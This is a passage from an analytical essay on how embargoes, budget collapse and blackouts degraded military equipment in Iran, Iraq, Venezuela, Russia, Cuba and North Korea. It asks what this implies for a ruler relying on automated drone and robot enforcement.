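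Over the next four years, combat reduced the force more than poor upkeep did. In July 1984 the CIA estimated that Iran had 230 fighters left, of which 70 worked. If the working share had stayed at its September 1980 level of 52%, about 120 would have worked. So Iran lost about 113 of the 163 working fighters because its fleet shrank, mostly from combat, and about 50 because upkeep got worse.

The F-14s were different, because Iran had lost only six of them in combat by then. Smithsonian Magazine attributes their decline to heavy flying and a lack of qualified technicians rather than a shortage of parts. The CIA, however, reported shortages of everything from tyres to radar components. Both accounts could be partly right, since heavy flying uses up parts and unqualified technicians waste them.

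Advanced equipment was the hardest to keep working. The electronic-warfare gear on Iran's F-4s, an older type of fighter, had decayed so badly that headquarters ordered crews to remove it. The F-14's long-range Phoenix missile needed a coolant that Iran lacked, and in 1986 a shortage of thermal batteries stopped its use altogether. Much as with the drone batteries in the invented example, spare airframes couldn't make up for the one part that had run out.

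### How Iran adapted

Iran tried to get parts from abroad. According to the CIA, tyres and seats were the easiest to find, while electronics usually came through several intermediaries at inflated prices. Parts for the F-14 were almost impossible to buy because only American firms made them, though smugglers did get some out. In 1985 American investigators arrested eight people on allegations of stealing F-14 parts from the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk for Iran. When the US Navy retired its F-14s in 2006, the Pentagon had them shredded to keep Iran from getting the parts.

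Iran was slow to make its own parts. By 1984 its state aircraft company had had little success making F-4 engine parts, even with Swiss and Filipino help. About 120 foreign technicians did or supervised the most difficult maintenance. A major F-4 overhaul took four to six months, up from two or three before the war. The drive for self-sufficiency eventually produced some key components, and Michigan Public reports that it also helped start Iran's missile and drone programmes.

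The F-14s were still useful. They flew patrols of four to six hours, refuelling in the air, and guarded the oil terminal at Khark Island. By some estimates, they shot down more than 160 Iraqi aircraft, although Smithsonian Magazine says that tampering with air force records makes any count impossible. Iranian pilots say that one or two F-14s could make an Iraqi formation turn back. The CIA, however, judged that the air force had never been a significant factor in the war.

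### Iraq under sanctions

Iraq lost its legal suppliers in August 1990, when the United Nations imposed sanctions after the invasion of Kuwait. But the Gulf War of early 1991 did far more damage to its air force than the sanctions did. *What Happened to the Iraqi Air Force?* (Haulman 2015), a study by a US Air Force historian, puts Iraq's fixed-wing combat aircraft at 729 before the war and 322 after it. The American-led coalition destroyed 286, and Iraqi pilots flew 121 to Iran, which kept them.

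Iraq lost 407 combat aircraft in three months of war and fewer than 200 in the next eleven years, which left it with about 135 by 2002. Sanctions caused only part of the later decline, because American and allied aircraft kept Iraqi planes out of two large no-fly zones, and Saddam Hussein repeatedly purged officers he suspected of plotting against him.

The figures for Iraq are no more certain than those for Iran. Cordesman (2003), in *Iraq War Note*, puts Iraq's combat aircraft at 316 just before the American invasion, with 50 to 60% of them serviceable, or about 160 to 190. He also quotes figures from the defence publisher Jane's that add up to 68 to 94 in service, including only one MiG-29 out of 17.

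Pollack (1998), in *Current Iraqi Military Capabilities*, reported that Iraq also couldn't buy enough parts, tools or lubricants for its army, and that weapons had rusted or been stripped of parts for other weapons. The army disbanded many divisions and gave the rest fewer weapons. But maintenance had been poor even before the sanctions, when most army formations rarely had more than two thirds of their vehicles working.

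An analysis by the Washington Institute lists other ways Iraq could make its parts last. Pilots could fly less, tank crews could train less, mechanics could leave worn components in place, and units could go into action with some equipment broken. These measures have drawbacks. By 2003, for example, some junior pilots were flying only 20 hours a year.

Iraq also smuggled in military equipment and parts. StrategyPage's *Procurement* (2003), a short item based on captured documents, says Iraq spent hundreds of millions of dollars on illegal American equipment and paid up to three times the normal price, often through several middlemen. One purchasing company described tank parts as air-conditioning systems on its paperwork. The Iraq Survey Group, which investigated Iraq's weapons programmes after the invasion, found that governments including Syria, Belarus and North Korea had supported the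 trade in conventional arms. According to The New York Sun's *China, France Aided Saddam with Weapons*, someone was still trying to supply Iraq with parts for an anti-aircraft missile 23 days before the invasion.

None of this gave Iraq a usable air force. No Iraqi aircraft took off to oppose the 2003 invasion, although Haulman thinks this was partly a choice by leaders who knew their pilots would lose.

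### Venezuela's F-16s

American support for Venezuela's F-16s ended in stages. In 2004 the United States barred new support contracts but honoured existing ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *Venezuela Arms Buys Irk U.S. Officials*. President Hugo Chávez then arranged to buy parts from Israel, but the deal collapsed after the United States intervened, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Venezuela Asserts Right to Give Jets to Cuba or China*. On 17 August 2006 the State Department revoked every remaining licence to export military goods to Venezuela, according to its notice *Bureau of Political-Military Affairs* (2006).

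Venezuela received 24 F-16s in the 1980s and had 21 or 22 left when the embargo began. By late 2024 only four were in the active fleet, according to TWZ's *The Unlikely Saga Of Venezuela's F-16s*, which warns that accurate data are hard to find. Breaking Defense's *While the US military grabbed Maduro, where was Venezuela's air force?* (2026) quotes an analyst who thought that up to six single-seat warplanes, presumably F-16s, could fly in January 2026, with few weapons available. So somewhere between a fifth and a third of the fleet was still usable after almost twenty years of embargo.

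Venezuela kept these few F-16s flying partly with black-market parts, and it fitted them with Israeli missiles and targeting equipment. Its main response was to change supplier. Russia delivered 24 Su-30 fighters between 2006 and 2008, and the Su-30 replaced the F-16 as the backbone of the air force. Only a ruler with plenty of money can get around an embargo by replacing a fleet, and Chávez had the money because oil prices were high.

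Politics also weakened Venezuela's armed forces. *The Wrong Stuff* (2012), a fiercely anti-Chávez essay in Small Wars Journal, says the government promoted large numbers of enlisted men for loyalty and pushed out experienced officers. It also reports that Venezuela's F-16s did not turn up for a 2010 exercise in Brazil, where the organisers had expected them.

### No seller, or no money

An embargo or a fiscal crisis can ground aircraft by cutting off spare parts. Iran in the 1980s often had the money for F-14 parts but no one willing to sell them. Russia after 1991 was closer to the position of a bankrupt government, which has willing sellers but can't pay them.

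Venezuela had both problems, and its two types of fighter allow a crude comparison. Russia was willing to support the Su-30s, but after years of economic crisis only about 12 of the remaining 21 were airworthy in January 2026. The F-16s had no legal supplier of American parts, and at best six of them could fly. This suggests that a lack of money and bad management can ground almost half a fleet without an embargo, and that an embargo makes things considerably worse. However, the F-16s are also more than twenty years older, which may explain some of the difference.

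An embargo is especially harmful to a ruler in a fiscal crisis because smuggled parts cost more. In the invented budget of 100 for a machine force, parts and software from abroad cost 25. At three times the price, the most that Iraq reportedly paid, they would cost 75. A ruler with a full budget could just afford this after spending 15 on wages and 10 on energy, but would have nothing left for new machines. If his funds then fell by 40, he would have 35 left for parts, less than half of what he needed.

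### Who kept control at home

None of these governments was overthrown by its own people because its aircraft stopped flying. The CIA reported that as many as 85% of Iran's air force officers opposed the ruling clerics, and the authorities twice arrested officers for plotting to bomb Ayatollah Khomeini's home. For a time, the authorities banned fighters on defensive patrol from coming within 65 kilometres of major cities. The shortage of parts weakened Iran against Iraq, but it also weakened the service that the clerics trusted least.

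Saddam relied on the Republican Guard, which made up about a fifth of his armed forces and whose main job was to protect him from an army rebellion, according to StrategyPage (2002). After 1991 he rebuilt it with men and equipment from the regular army's best divisions, the Washington Institute reports. Iraq also used money from the UN's oil-for-food programme, which was meant for civilian needs, to buy food, fuel, vehicle parts and perks for officers. In 1996 Iraqi troops captured the Kurdish city of Irbil, which was inside a no-fly zone closed to Iraqi aircraft.

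The Republican Guard had tanks, so Saddam's control depended partly on machines that needed parts. He gave the working ones to his most loyal soldiers. A ruler short of drone parts could likewise send his best drones to the capital and leave the rest to the provinces. That might protect him from a coup or a march on the palace, but not from protests in twenty cities at once.

Loyal F-16 pilots helped save Venezuela's president during a coup attempt in November 1992, when they shot down at least three rebel aircraft, according to TWZ. But the armed forces were split, and the pilots had to choose a side. Chávez, whose supporters had launched the coup attempt, later built up a militia separate from the regular forces.

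When American forces seized Venezuela's ruler, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, there were no reports that Venezuelan fighter jets had resisted. Better-maintained jets might not have helped, because the raid was a surprise and American strikes hit at least two air bases. The state's enforcers survived the loss of both the jets and Maduro, and in the days that followed the defence minister and the head of the air force kept their posts under an interim president.

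People still did the enforcing, as in Lahore and Islamabad, so the survival of these governments is weak evidence about how a ruler who depends on machines would fare.

Automation might prevent one kind of damage that all three countries suffered. Each government purged or pushed out air force officers it distrusted. Iran and Venezuela lost experienced pilots as a result, and Haulman thinks Iraq's air force was left without the leaders it needed to recover. A ruler with pilotless machines would have less reason to remove officers. But he would still have to trust the ground crews, and the CIA reported that Iranian technicians had sabotaged fighters, causing one to crash in 1982. The agency attributed much of the sabotage to the technicians' rivalry with pilots, which might fade if there were no pilots.

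### Drones built from commercial parts

Patrol drones should be much easier to keep flying than F-14s, because civilians buy the same motors, batteries, cameras and processors in large quantities. Iran's air force offers some evidence. At the end of 1983, when at most 20 of its F-14s worked, the CIA judged that all 12 of its military Boeing 747s and eight of its nine 707s were operational. Airlines worldwide flew both types, and Iran bought parts for them by re-registering its military aircraft as civilian. The Boeings were also simpler than the F-14 and saw much less combat, so the supply of parts explains only some of the difference.

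Evidence from 2025 and 2026 also shows that sanctions did not stop Russia's grey-market purchases of processors or the trade in weapons components that Reuters traced to Iran. A buyer can ship a small electric motor for a police drone without a false label, because it looks much like one for a camera drone.

Cheap drones are also easy to cannibalise for parts, since a ruler may have thousands of the same model. But their batteries wear out long before their frames, so old drones can't supply fresh ones, and the ruler would need a steady supply from abroad. Iran, by contrast, could keep a handful of F-14s flying with an occasional smuggled part. Importing batteries would also require hard currency, which a ruler can lose to a blockade or a crash in export prices.

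China makes many of these parts and hasn't joined the Western sanctions on Russia or Iran. So Russia's and Iran's success in building drones doesn't show what would happen to a ruler whom China also refused to supply. He could still look for smugglers, but he would be competing for far fewer parts, perhaps at prices closer to those Iraq paid.

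## What did the decay of Soviet military hardware after 1991 show?

The Soviet collapse of 1991 left Russia with a vast arsenal and an economy that shrank almost every year until 1999. Russia bought most of its weapons from its own factories, so it could get spare parts without smugglers and pay in roubles, but it was short even of roubles. Its armed forces are therefore good evidence of what happens to a large stock of machines when the budget behind it disappears.

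### How far the money fell

Sköns, Loose-Weintraub and colleagues (2001), in *Military expenditure and arms production*, estimate that Russian military spending fell by more than 60% in real terms between 1992 and 1998, then rose by 24% in 1999 and about 16% in 2000. SIPRI, the Stockholm research institute that publishes these estimates, put spending in 1999 at 53% below its 1992 level. These figures imply that spending was about 62% below its 1992 level in 1998 and 45% below it in 2000.

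Weapons spending in 1992 was already about 75% lower than in 1988, according to FAS, an American scientists' group. Some of the cut was deliberate, because the Cold War was over and most countries were spending less on their armed forces. But most of them cut by less than a third over the whole decade, so the end of the Cold War explains only part of Russia's cut.

These percentages are more reliable than any dollar figure. Lambeth (2001), in *The Continuing Crisis of Russian Air Power*, notes that Russia's official defence budget for 2000 was about $5 billion, roughly what Singapore spent. But a London institute put Russia's real military spending in 1999 as high as $57 billion.

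The table shows yearly spending and the number of new aircraft the Russian air force received. The aircraft numbers come from Lambeth. The spending figures come from Sköns and colleagues and cover all of Central and Eastern Europe, where Russia's budget heavily influenced the trend.

| Year | Regional military spending ($ billion, 1998 prices) | New aircraft for the Russian air force |
|---|---|---|
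| 1992 | 95.3 | 77 |
| 1993 | 84.5 | 66 |
| 1994 | 86.5 | 29 |
| 1995 | 60.4 | 31 |
| 1996 | 55.3 | 19 |
| 1997 | 58.8 | 6 |
| 1998 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the 1980s, the Soviet air force and air defence force together received an average of more than 400 new aircraft a year. The Russian air force received 228 in the seven years from 1992 to 1998.

### Purchases, then training, then repair

New aircraft were among the first things cut. Deliveries fell by 62% between 1992 and 1994, while regional spending fell by only 9%. SIPRI explained the severe cuts in arms buying at the time by noting that personnel costs were hard to reduce when budgets fell. Buying less also does little immediate harm. The Soviet air force had about 13,000 aircraft in 1990 and received some 400 new ones a year, so a year without deliveries would have reduced its fleet by only about 3%.

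Training suffered next. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that by January 1995 the army had held no large manoeuvres for two years because it lacked the funds. Pilots still flew, but very little. According to FAS, they need at least 80 hours a year to stay proficient and 150 to 200 for high combat readiness. The last figure below comes from the reference service Military Periscope, and the rest come from Lambeth.

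| Year | Group | Average hours flown |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Bomber crews | 21 |
| 1999 | Bomber crews | 20 |
| About 1999 | Fighter pilots | 14–16 |
| About 1999 | Ground-attack pilots | 22–24 |
| About 1999 | Transport crews | about 60 |
| 2000 | Average front-line pilot | 25–30 |
| 2007 | Junior officers | over 40 |

The main reason was a lack of fuel. In 2000 the air force received money for 500,000 tons of jet fuel, a fifth of what it said it needed for minimum training. Some pilots hadn't flown for four years or more. The Moscow Times' *Air Force Cuts Warning* reports that Boris Gromov, a deputy defence minister, blamed lost skills and fuel shortages for at least 20 accidents that killed 80 people in one year.

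Neglected repairs eventually grounded many aircraft. Lambeth reports that 61% of front-line aircraft were in working order in 1999, ranging from 55 to 81% by type. A count published in March 2001 put the share at about 46%, though the two figures may rest on different definitions of "working". The air force also considered 32% of its whole inventory permanently unserviceable, and mechanics routinely cannibalised aircraft for parts. The working shares are similar to the 57% for Venezuela's Su-30s.

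The order is better understood as the one in which the damage became serious, and it wasn't strict, since money for repairs was already short by 1994. A pilot's lack of flying time doesn't show in a parked aircraft, but commanders can't overlook an aircraft that won't start.

Personnel pay came ahead of all three. The air force received less than 48% of the budget it requested for 1998, the year it merged with the air defence force, and spent nearly all of it on personnel benefits and the merger. Even with this priority, pay wasn't fully protected, and the armed forces ran up large wage arrears, though these did not bring down the government.

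### How the inherited stock hid the loss

Russia could go without new aircraft for years because it had inherited so many. At 400 a year, the Soviet Union would have received about 4,000 aircraft in the 1980s, twice the roughly 2,000 that Russia still had in line service by 2001. Ukraine and other new states had taken some of the Soviet aircraft, but Russia could still retire its oldest models and keep newer ones. By 2001, only 1% of its aircraft were less than five years old, and more than 48% were over fifteen.

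Lambeth also points out that the flyable aircraft lasted longer because they hardly flew, but this meant pilots got little practice. Senior pilots took most of the available flying hours so that regimental commanders could show on paper that they had enough top-rated men for alert duty. Staff exercises on maps replaced most real exercises. Anyone counting aircraft and qualified pilots would have missed much of the decline.

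The military could also earn money from the stock. In 1998 the air force made 98.7 million roubles by carrying commercial passengers and cargo in its transport planes, and spent it on housing, other staff needs and basic upkeep. Russia also got more Soviet hardware without paying cash when Ukraine handed over 11 heavy bombers and 575 cruise missiles in exchange for $285 million off its debt for Russian gas. Ukraine had first asked for $3 billion for all the Soviet aircraft and equipment it had inherited.

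Soviet weapons remained usable for different lengths of time after 1991, depending on the type, but pilots lost their skills much sooner than the hardware wore out. The Russian air force's head of procurement expected many of its aircraft to reach the end of their service lives by 2005, about 14 years after the Soviet collapse. The Tu-95MS bombers, the oldest of which dated from the mid-1980s, were expected to serve until at least 2020. SIPRI found that a substantial share of Russia's Soviet-era heavy weapons was still in use around 2020, though Russia hadn't significantly modernised most of them.

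### The nuclear forces had priority and decayed anyway

The Russian government tried to shield its nuclear forces, which received more than 80% of the money for procurement and research. Even so, only half of the bomber fleet was in working order in late 1998, including two of the six Tu-160s, its most modern heavy bombers.

The satellites that watched for American missile launches also deteriorated. Only three were active in February 1999, and the main satellite network was blind twice a day, once for nearly six hours and once for about an hour. These figures come from Pavel Podvig, a researcher quoted in *Discussion on the Current Status of Russian Early Warning System*, from the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies at MIPT. In *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002), Podvig judged that the whole system, including radars, could detect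 a massive attack but that Russia couldn't rely on it to detect individual launches.

The decay had causes besides a lack of money. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, reports that Latvia made Russia dismantle a radar on Latvian territory, which more money could not have prevented. The Soviet system also had gaps before the decay began.

Leftover hardware also slowed the decline of Russia's warning satellites. Hendrickx writes in *EKS*, a history of the newer warning satellites, that Russia kept launching the old types until the early 2010s, largely from a Soviet stockpile. It couldn't afford to begin a replacement project until about 2000. The stockpile of finished satellites therefore lasted about twenty years, but too few satellites were working in orbit to keep watch all day.

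### What returned with the oil money

The recovery began when oil prices rose and a weaker rouble helped exporters. According to SIPRI, Russian military spending grew by 175% in real terms between 2000 and 2019. If these figures can be combined with the earlier series, spending in 2019 was about 50% higher than in 1992.

Flying hours rose fairly quickly once funding increased. An extra 200,000 tons of fuel in 2007 helped raise junior officers' flying time by about 10 hours in a year, although they still flew only about half the minimum FAS gives. New equipment took longer. In 2006 the air force began a programme to renew its whole fleet, and between 2010 and 2019 Russia spent nearly 40% of its military budget on procurement, a larger share than any NATO member.

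Entirely new designs were the slowest to arrive. Russia planned to have 2,300 Armata tanks and at least 55 Su-57 fighters by 2020, but neither had reached operational units by 2019. The early-warning satellites still aren't back to full strength. Four of the new type may have been working in January 2026, and Russian strategic nuclear forces' *Early warning* says reliable detection would probably need ten. By then, Russia had been spending more for 25 years, apart from a few lean years.

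This suggests that a ruler who relied on machines wouldn't get the whole force back as soon as a fiscal crisis ended. Fuel and repairs could return some drones to service within months, but a factory that had lost its skilled workers or suppliers might take years to recover.

### Grozny

The war in Chechnya, a republic in the North Caucasus that had declared independence in 1991, severely tested the Russian army. On New Year's Eve 1994, about 6,000 soldiers pushed into the capital, Grozny, in armoured columns. Their commanders had told them not to expect a fight. *Russia's Chechen Wars 1994-2000* (Oliker 2001) describes how Chechen fighters disabled the first and last vehicles in a column, then destroyed the rest from basements and upper floors. Hundreds of Russian soldiers died, and the army needed about a month to take the city.

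Some of the equipment was in bad condition. Grau and Thomas (2023) report in *‘Soft Log’ and Concrete Conyons* that 646 vehicles arrived in the region broken because there had been no money to repair them, although their counts by type add up to only 596. These included 217 armoured vehicles, about a tenth of the 2,221 that took part over two months. But mechanics had to repair them before the fighting began, so their condition on arrival explains little about the disaster on New Year's Eve. In all, 38% of the armoured vehicles were out of action at some point, including those the Chechens had hit. Oliker adds that some tanks went into battle without reactive armour, the explosive blocks that protect against anti-tank rockets.

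The soldiers' lack of training was harder to fix in three weeks. Oliker writes that the army had held no regimental or divisional field exercise since 1992 and was receiving perhaps 30 to 40% of the funds and supplies it needed. Many gunners couldn't aim and fire from a moving vehicle. Infantrymen stayed inside their armoured carriers because they wrongly thought they were safer there. An eyewitness account in *Russia's Military Nadir* (The National Interest) reports that captured soldiers from a supposedly crack division were conscripts, several with less than six months' training.

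Poor planning also did a lot of damage, and better planning would have cost very little money. Only weeks earlier, the rebels had destroyed a tank column of pro-Moscow Chechens in the same city, but Russian commanders largely ignored the lesson. According to Finch's *Why the Russian Military Failed in Chechnya* (1998), detailed planning began just two weeks before the invasion. Russian units also broadcast over open radio channels, so the Chechens could listen in.

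Finch quotes a description of the army as "close to mutiny" by the start of January 1995. Pay arrears may have contributed, but Finch's explanation is that soldiers had sworn not to use force against their own people, and the Chechens were legally Russian citizens. General Vorobyov, the deputy commander of the ground forces, gave up his post rather than lead the operation. He thought it criminal to use the army against its own people, and Finch says he also objected to taking such an unprepared force into combat.

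Three comparisons help to separate these causes, though other factors also differed in each. The Chechens fought with weapons from the same Soviet arsenal, most of which departing Russian troops had left behind or sold in 1992. Their success suggests that the weapons' age mattered less than their users' skill. But they relied mainly on rifles and rocket launchers, which need much less upkeep than tanks, and they were defending a city they knew.

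The Russians did better once they had sent in more experienced troops and new commanders. But their force in Chechnya had also grown to 30,000 by February, and aircraft had started to support the ground attack on the city.

At the time of the second battle for Grozny, in the winter of 1999 to 2000, Russia's air force had old aircraft and too few spare parts, and its pilots were flying about 20 hours a year. Yet Oliker finds that the army planned and coordinated its attack much better than in the first battle, even though it had again failed to prepare for street fighting. It also relied much more on bombardment, so its better results weren't all due to skill.

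These comparisons suggest that poor planning and training probably mattered more than worn-out equipment in the disaster of New Year's Eve. But nobody can separate the effect of training from that of the budget, because the same shortage of money left vehicles unrepaired and exercises cancelled. It is also impossible to tell how many of the reluctant soldiers would have fought willingly in a well-prepared army.

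A machine force might avoid some of this damage. A drone doesn't lose its flying ability in storage, and it wouldn't hide inside an armoured carrier. Its operators would still get out of practice without exercises, which are also one of the main ways to find faults before an emergency. A ruler who cancelled exercises to save money might not discover until an uprising that his drones couldn't communicate with one another.

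### Why the government survived

President Boris Yeltsin lost Grozny again in August 1996, and Russian forces soon left Chechnya, but he stayed in power until he resigned at the end of 1999. Russia's experience shows that machines deteriorate in a fiscal collapse, even when the country makes its own and has inherited thousands. Because wages went unpaid in the same years that the hardware decayed, it can't show whether the decay of machines alone would endanger a ruler.

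The decay also mattered less in Moscow than in Chechnya, because Yeltsin needed only a little of the arsenal to keep power. Defence minister Pavel Grachev had said that the army would stay out of politics, but during Yeltsin's armed confrontation with parliament in October 1993 he took Yeltsin's side and provided a company of T-80 tanks, which was enough to force the deputies out of their building. The condition of Russia's other tanks made no difference, but Yeltsin might have lost power if Grachev or the tank crews had refused to help him.

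Even a bankrupt government can find fuel and parts for one company of tanks, but controlling a rebellious region takes far more. In Grozny, Russia used 2,221 armoured vehicles and needed 6,700 trucks to supply its ground forces, and it held the city for only about a year and a half.

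## Can power cuts and fuel shortages disable automated enforcement?

Cameras and patrol robots need electricity every day, unlike tanks, which need fuel when they go into action. Electricity often runs short in a fiscal crisis because the government can't pay for fuel or power station repairs. Blackouts bring angry people into the streets, and if the ruler relies on machines to control them, the blackouts may weaken that control on the same night.

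### How much electricity the machines would use

Suppose a ruler has 10,000 patrol robots that each draw 0.5 kilowatts for 12 hours a day, and a million cameras that each draw 10 watts around the clock. The robots use 60 megawatt-hours (MWh) a day, an average of 2.5 megawatts (MW), and the cameras need another 10 MW. These machines also depend on computers to analyse the video, cooling for those computers, and a mobile network. The table adds rough, invented figures for each.

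| Part of the system | Assumption | Average load (MW) | Use per day (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol robots | 10,000 at 0.5 kW, half the day | 2.5 | 60 |
| Cameras | 1 million at 10 W | 10 | 240 |
| Data centres | 20 W per camera | 20 | 480 |
| Cooling | half the data centres' load | 10 | 240 |
| Mobile base stations | 5,000 at 3 kW | 15 | 360 |
| **Total** | | **57.5** | **1,380** |

Even a very weak grid could power the enforcement system. Cuba's state utility expected to have 1,058 MW available on the evening of 1 December 2026, against a peak demand of 2,780 MW, according to The Rio Times' *Cuba Outages Persist as Plant Unit Due Back* (2026). The robots and cameras alone would have used 1.2% of the available power, and the whole system about 5%. Switching the system off would barely have helped other customers, because the utility was about 1,750 MW short.

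Diesel generators could also run the system. If they produced 3.5 kilowatt-hours per litre, they would burn about 2,500 barrels a day. That is about 2.5% of Cuba's normal needs, which are a little over 100,000 barrels of oil a day according to Diario Libre's *Cuba repite proceso para reponer la electricidad tras el quinto apagón nacional* (2026). The fuel would be much harder to find under the American fuel blockade. In September 2026 the United States itself sold Cuba 343,000 barrels of fuel, and the generators would have burned more than a fifth of that amount that month.

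Finding enough electricity is therefore a fairly small problem for a ruler who powers his machines first, but delivering it without interruption to thousands of scattered sites is much harder.

### The network fails before the robots

A camera without a backup battery stops as soon as the power goes out, but a 10-watt camera needs only 0.24 kilowatt-hours a day, so a battery for it is cheap. A robot carries its own battery and can probably finish its shift. A mobile network's base station that draws 3 kilowatts needs 72 kilowatt-hours a day, 300 times as much as the camera. The network is therefore likely to fail, as Nigeria's police network did, while many of the machines it connects still have power.

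Cuba's phone network has had the same trouble. An official of ETECSA, the state telecoms company, admitted that its equipment could not run for more than 24 hours without grid power, according to CiberCuba's *ETECSA acknowledges that power outages are leaving areas of Sancti Spíritus* (2026). In Matanzas province, 51% of the 468 base stations have no backup, de León Reyes (2026) reported for state radio. Cuba's Ministry of Communications describes a plan to replace 1,075 sets of batteries across the country. Cuban blackouts often last more than 20 hours. By comparison, Spain plans to make operators maintain mobile coverage for four hours in a blackout, and only for 75% of the population, according to its Ministry for Digital Transformation's *Óscar López anuncia que el Gobierno obligará a mantener la cobertura móvil* (2026).

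elTOQUE's *This Is How Internet Is Being Rationed in Cuba* (2026) describes what happened in the city of Cárdenas in March, when the generator at the telephone exchange broke down. The batteries soon ran out, and ETECSA had to borrow a generator from another institution. It then decided to run the generators in several towns for only six hours a day, in three two-hour blocks, if there was fuel. A state newspaper published the hours. A police force that depended on this network would have been cut off every day between three in the afternoon and seven in the evening, and protesters would have known it.

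Data centres would probably last longer, because there are few of them and a ruler can give each one a generator and a guarded fuel tank. The cooling systems need backup power too, since servers can overheat within minutes without cooling.

The effect of a network outage depends on how much the machines can do without a connection. A drone on a preset route can keep flying, and a camera can store its video, but nobody sees the pictures until later. A robot that needs an operator's approval has to stop or act without it. The ruler may also cut the network himself. CiberCuba's *Darkness in Havana* reports that the authorities shut off mobile internet in several districts to stop videos of a blackout protest from spreading. A ruler could do that safely only if his machines ran on a separate network.

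### Cuba's blackouts and the police

Cuba's grid has collapsed repeatedly since October 2024, when a general blackout lasted more than 70 hours, according to Global Voices' *‘Buy solar panels,’ Cuban officials say* (2024). The power stations are old and badly maintained, and the American fuel blockade, which began in January 2026, has made the shortages much worse. TV Azteca's *Crisis energética en Cuba* (2026) reports eight national collapses that year by late October, the most recent on 18 September. Outages continued between collapses, and on 30 November the utility was cutting customers off at every hour of the day.

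The blackouts brought people out to protest. The human rights group Cubalex documented 766 protests in the first half of 2026, according to Infobae's *El incendio en una central termoeléctrica de Cuba* (2026), though some may not have been about electricity. Reuters' *Protests flare across Havana as power cuts deepen amid US blockade* (2026) describes crowds of hundreds in May blocking roads in Havana with burning rubbish and shouting for the lights to come back on. Power cuts also stop the water supply. In Luyanó, a district of Havana, people who blocked a street in July had gone more than 45 hours without electricity and three days without water.

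Blackouts did much less to keep the police away. Diario de Cuba's *Nuevas protestas por los apagones tensan al régimen cubano* (2026) reports that police cleared the street in Luyanó and that the authorities detained at least 24 people. At another protest, a truck brought soldiers and plainclothes agents while police filmed the crowd, apparently to identify people later. 14ymedio's *La recuperación del sistema eléctrico avanza lentamente entre protestas* (2026) reports that police turned up in Old Havana to keep a protest from growing on the night of 11 July, when much of the country had no electricity, water or internet. That date was the fifth anniversary of Cuba's largest recent protests, so the police had probably planned for trouble and relied less on last-minute communication.

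Police deployments sometimes failed. In June, protesters in Central Havana pushed the police back, and residents of Artemisa made a patrol withdraw after it had detained a young man, according to CiberCuba's *Protesters push back the police during a nighttime demonstration in Central Havana* (2026). These outlets oppose the government and may be keen to report its setbacks, but they also report the many successful deployments.

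Cuban police seem to have had fuel when other people did not. Translating Cuba's *Havana* reports that at least four patrol cars and several motorcycles went to remove young people swimming off Havana's seafront, and that an angry witness remarked that there was fuel for this. It isn't clear what happened to Cuba's fixed police cameras during the blackouts. Officers who film a crowd by hand need only a charged battery, and can carry the recording back to the station if the network is down.

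### Venezuela's week without power

Venezuela's national blackout began on 7 March 2019, during a power struggle between President Nicolás Maduro and opposition leader Juan Guaidó, who claimed to be interim president. Experts blamed poor maintenance and the loss of skilled engineers, while the government blamed sabotage. The monitoring group NetBlocks (2019) found that a second outage on 9 March, a day for which Guaidó had called large protests, took 96% of the country's telecoms infrastructure offline. NetBlocks reported that 80% of the country was still disconnected after 68 hours. After 119 hours, connectivity had recovered to only 63%, according to CSIS's *Venezuela’s Man-Made Power Outage* (2019). Another outage on 29 March took 90% of the infrastructure offline.

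These figures describe public networks, and police radios may have kept working. Police could still make arrests. The Express Tribune (2019) reported that the rights group Foro Penal had counted 124 arrests for protesting and more than 200 for looting by 14 March. But the group's director said that anarchy and widespread looting had taken hold in Maracaibo, Venezuela's second-largest city. The police may have been unable to coordinate there, or the government may have cared more about protecting itself in Caracas than about shops in Maracaibo. There seems to be no good public record of whether police cameras or barracks had backup power.

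The blackout hurt the opposition too. CSIS points out that Venezuelans organised mainly through social media, which most of them could no longer reach. A blackout can therefore help a ruler whose police have their own radios. It would help him much less if his robots used the same network as the protesters' phones. Havana's protesters could communicate without a network by banging pots, which people could hear across a whole district.

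### North Korea's long shortage

North Korea's energy crisis lasted for years and was mainly a shortage of supply. Its oil imports fell from an average of 2.6 million tons a year in the mid-1980s to 1.5 million in the 1990s, after supplies from the former Soviet Union were interrupted, according to FAS. Williams, Von Hippel and Hayes (2000), in *Fuel and Famine*, call inadequate energy an immediate cause of the collapse in farming. Yet the regime survived both the crisis and the accompanying famine.

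*An Estimate of Energy Use in the Armed Forces* (Von Hippel and Hayes, 1997) estimates that the military used 19% of the country's petroleum products in 1990. Suppose that total consumption later fell by 42%, in line with oil imports, while the military used as much fuel as before. Its share would have risen to 33%, and everyone else would have had 52% less. The military probably wasn't fully protected, so this is an upper limit on how much fuel the regime could have diverted to it, but it gives some idea of how a ruler can push most of a shortage onto civilians.

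Human forces also need fuel, especially to reach a distant revolt, and more than a third of the North Korean military's petroleum went to trucks weighing two and a half tonnes. But soldiers posted in a town can walk to a protest. North Korea relied on soldiers, police and informers in the 1990s, and few of them stopped working during power cuts. This case is weak evidence of how cameras and communications would hold up, because the state had so little automated enforcement.

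### The submarine base that didn't pay its bill

Cuba and North Korea lacked fuel. Russia in the 1990s often had enough electricity, but its armed forces didn't pay for it. The Jamestown Foundation reports that power companies could not cut off military sites over unpaid bills until a government directive of 27 July 1995 gave them that right.

On 21 September the power company Kolenergo cut off electricity to a Northern Fleet submarine base at Gadzhievo, near Murmansk. The fleet owed it 20 billion roubles, about $4.5 million. The submarines needed electricity to cool their reactors. According to the news agency Itar-Tass, the backup supply failed on at least one submarine, and its reactor was in danger of overheating. Hughes reported for the Associated Press that sailors in bulletproof vests entered two substations and forced the engineers at gunpoint to turn the power back on. The fleet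 then took over every substation serving its nuclear sites on the Kola Peninsula.

The fleet denied this. Its press office said that the base commander had only telephoned the power station and that all the submarines' equipment had worked perfectly. Kolenergo confirmed the story about the call, according to Green Left's *Russian nuclear subs*. Both organisations had reasons to play the matter down, and the troops probably did go in, although the main evidence for this comes from news agencies whose accounts differ in detail. A year later, Jamestown Foundation's *Gas Cut Off to Nuclear Sub Base* (1996), citing the agency Interfax, said that the fleet's commander had sent troops into the power plants and that the government had then banned such cuts.

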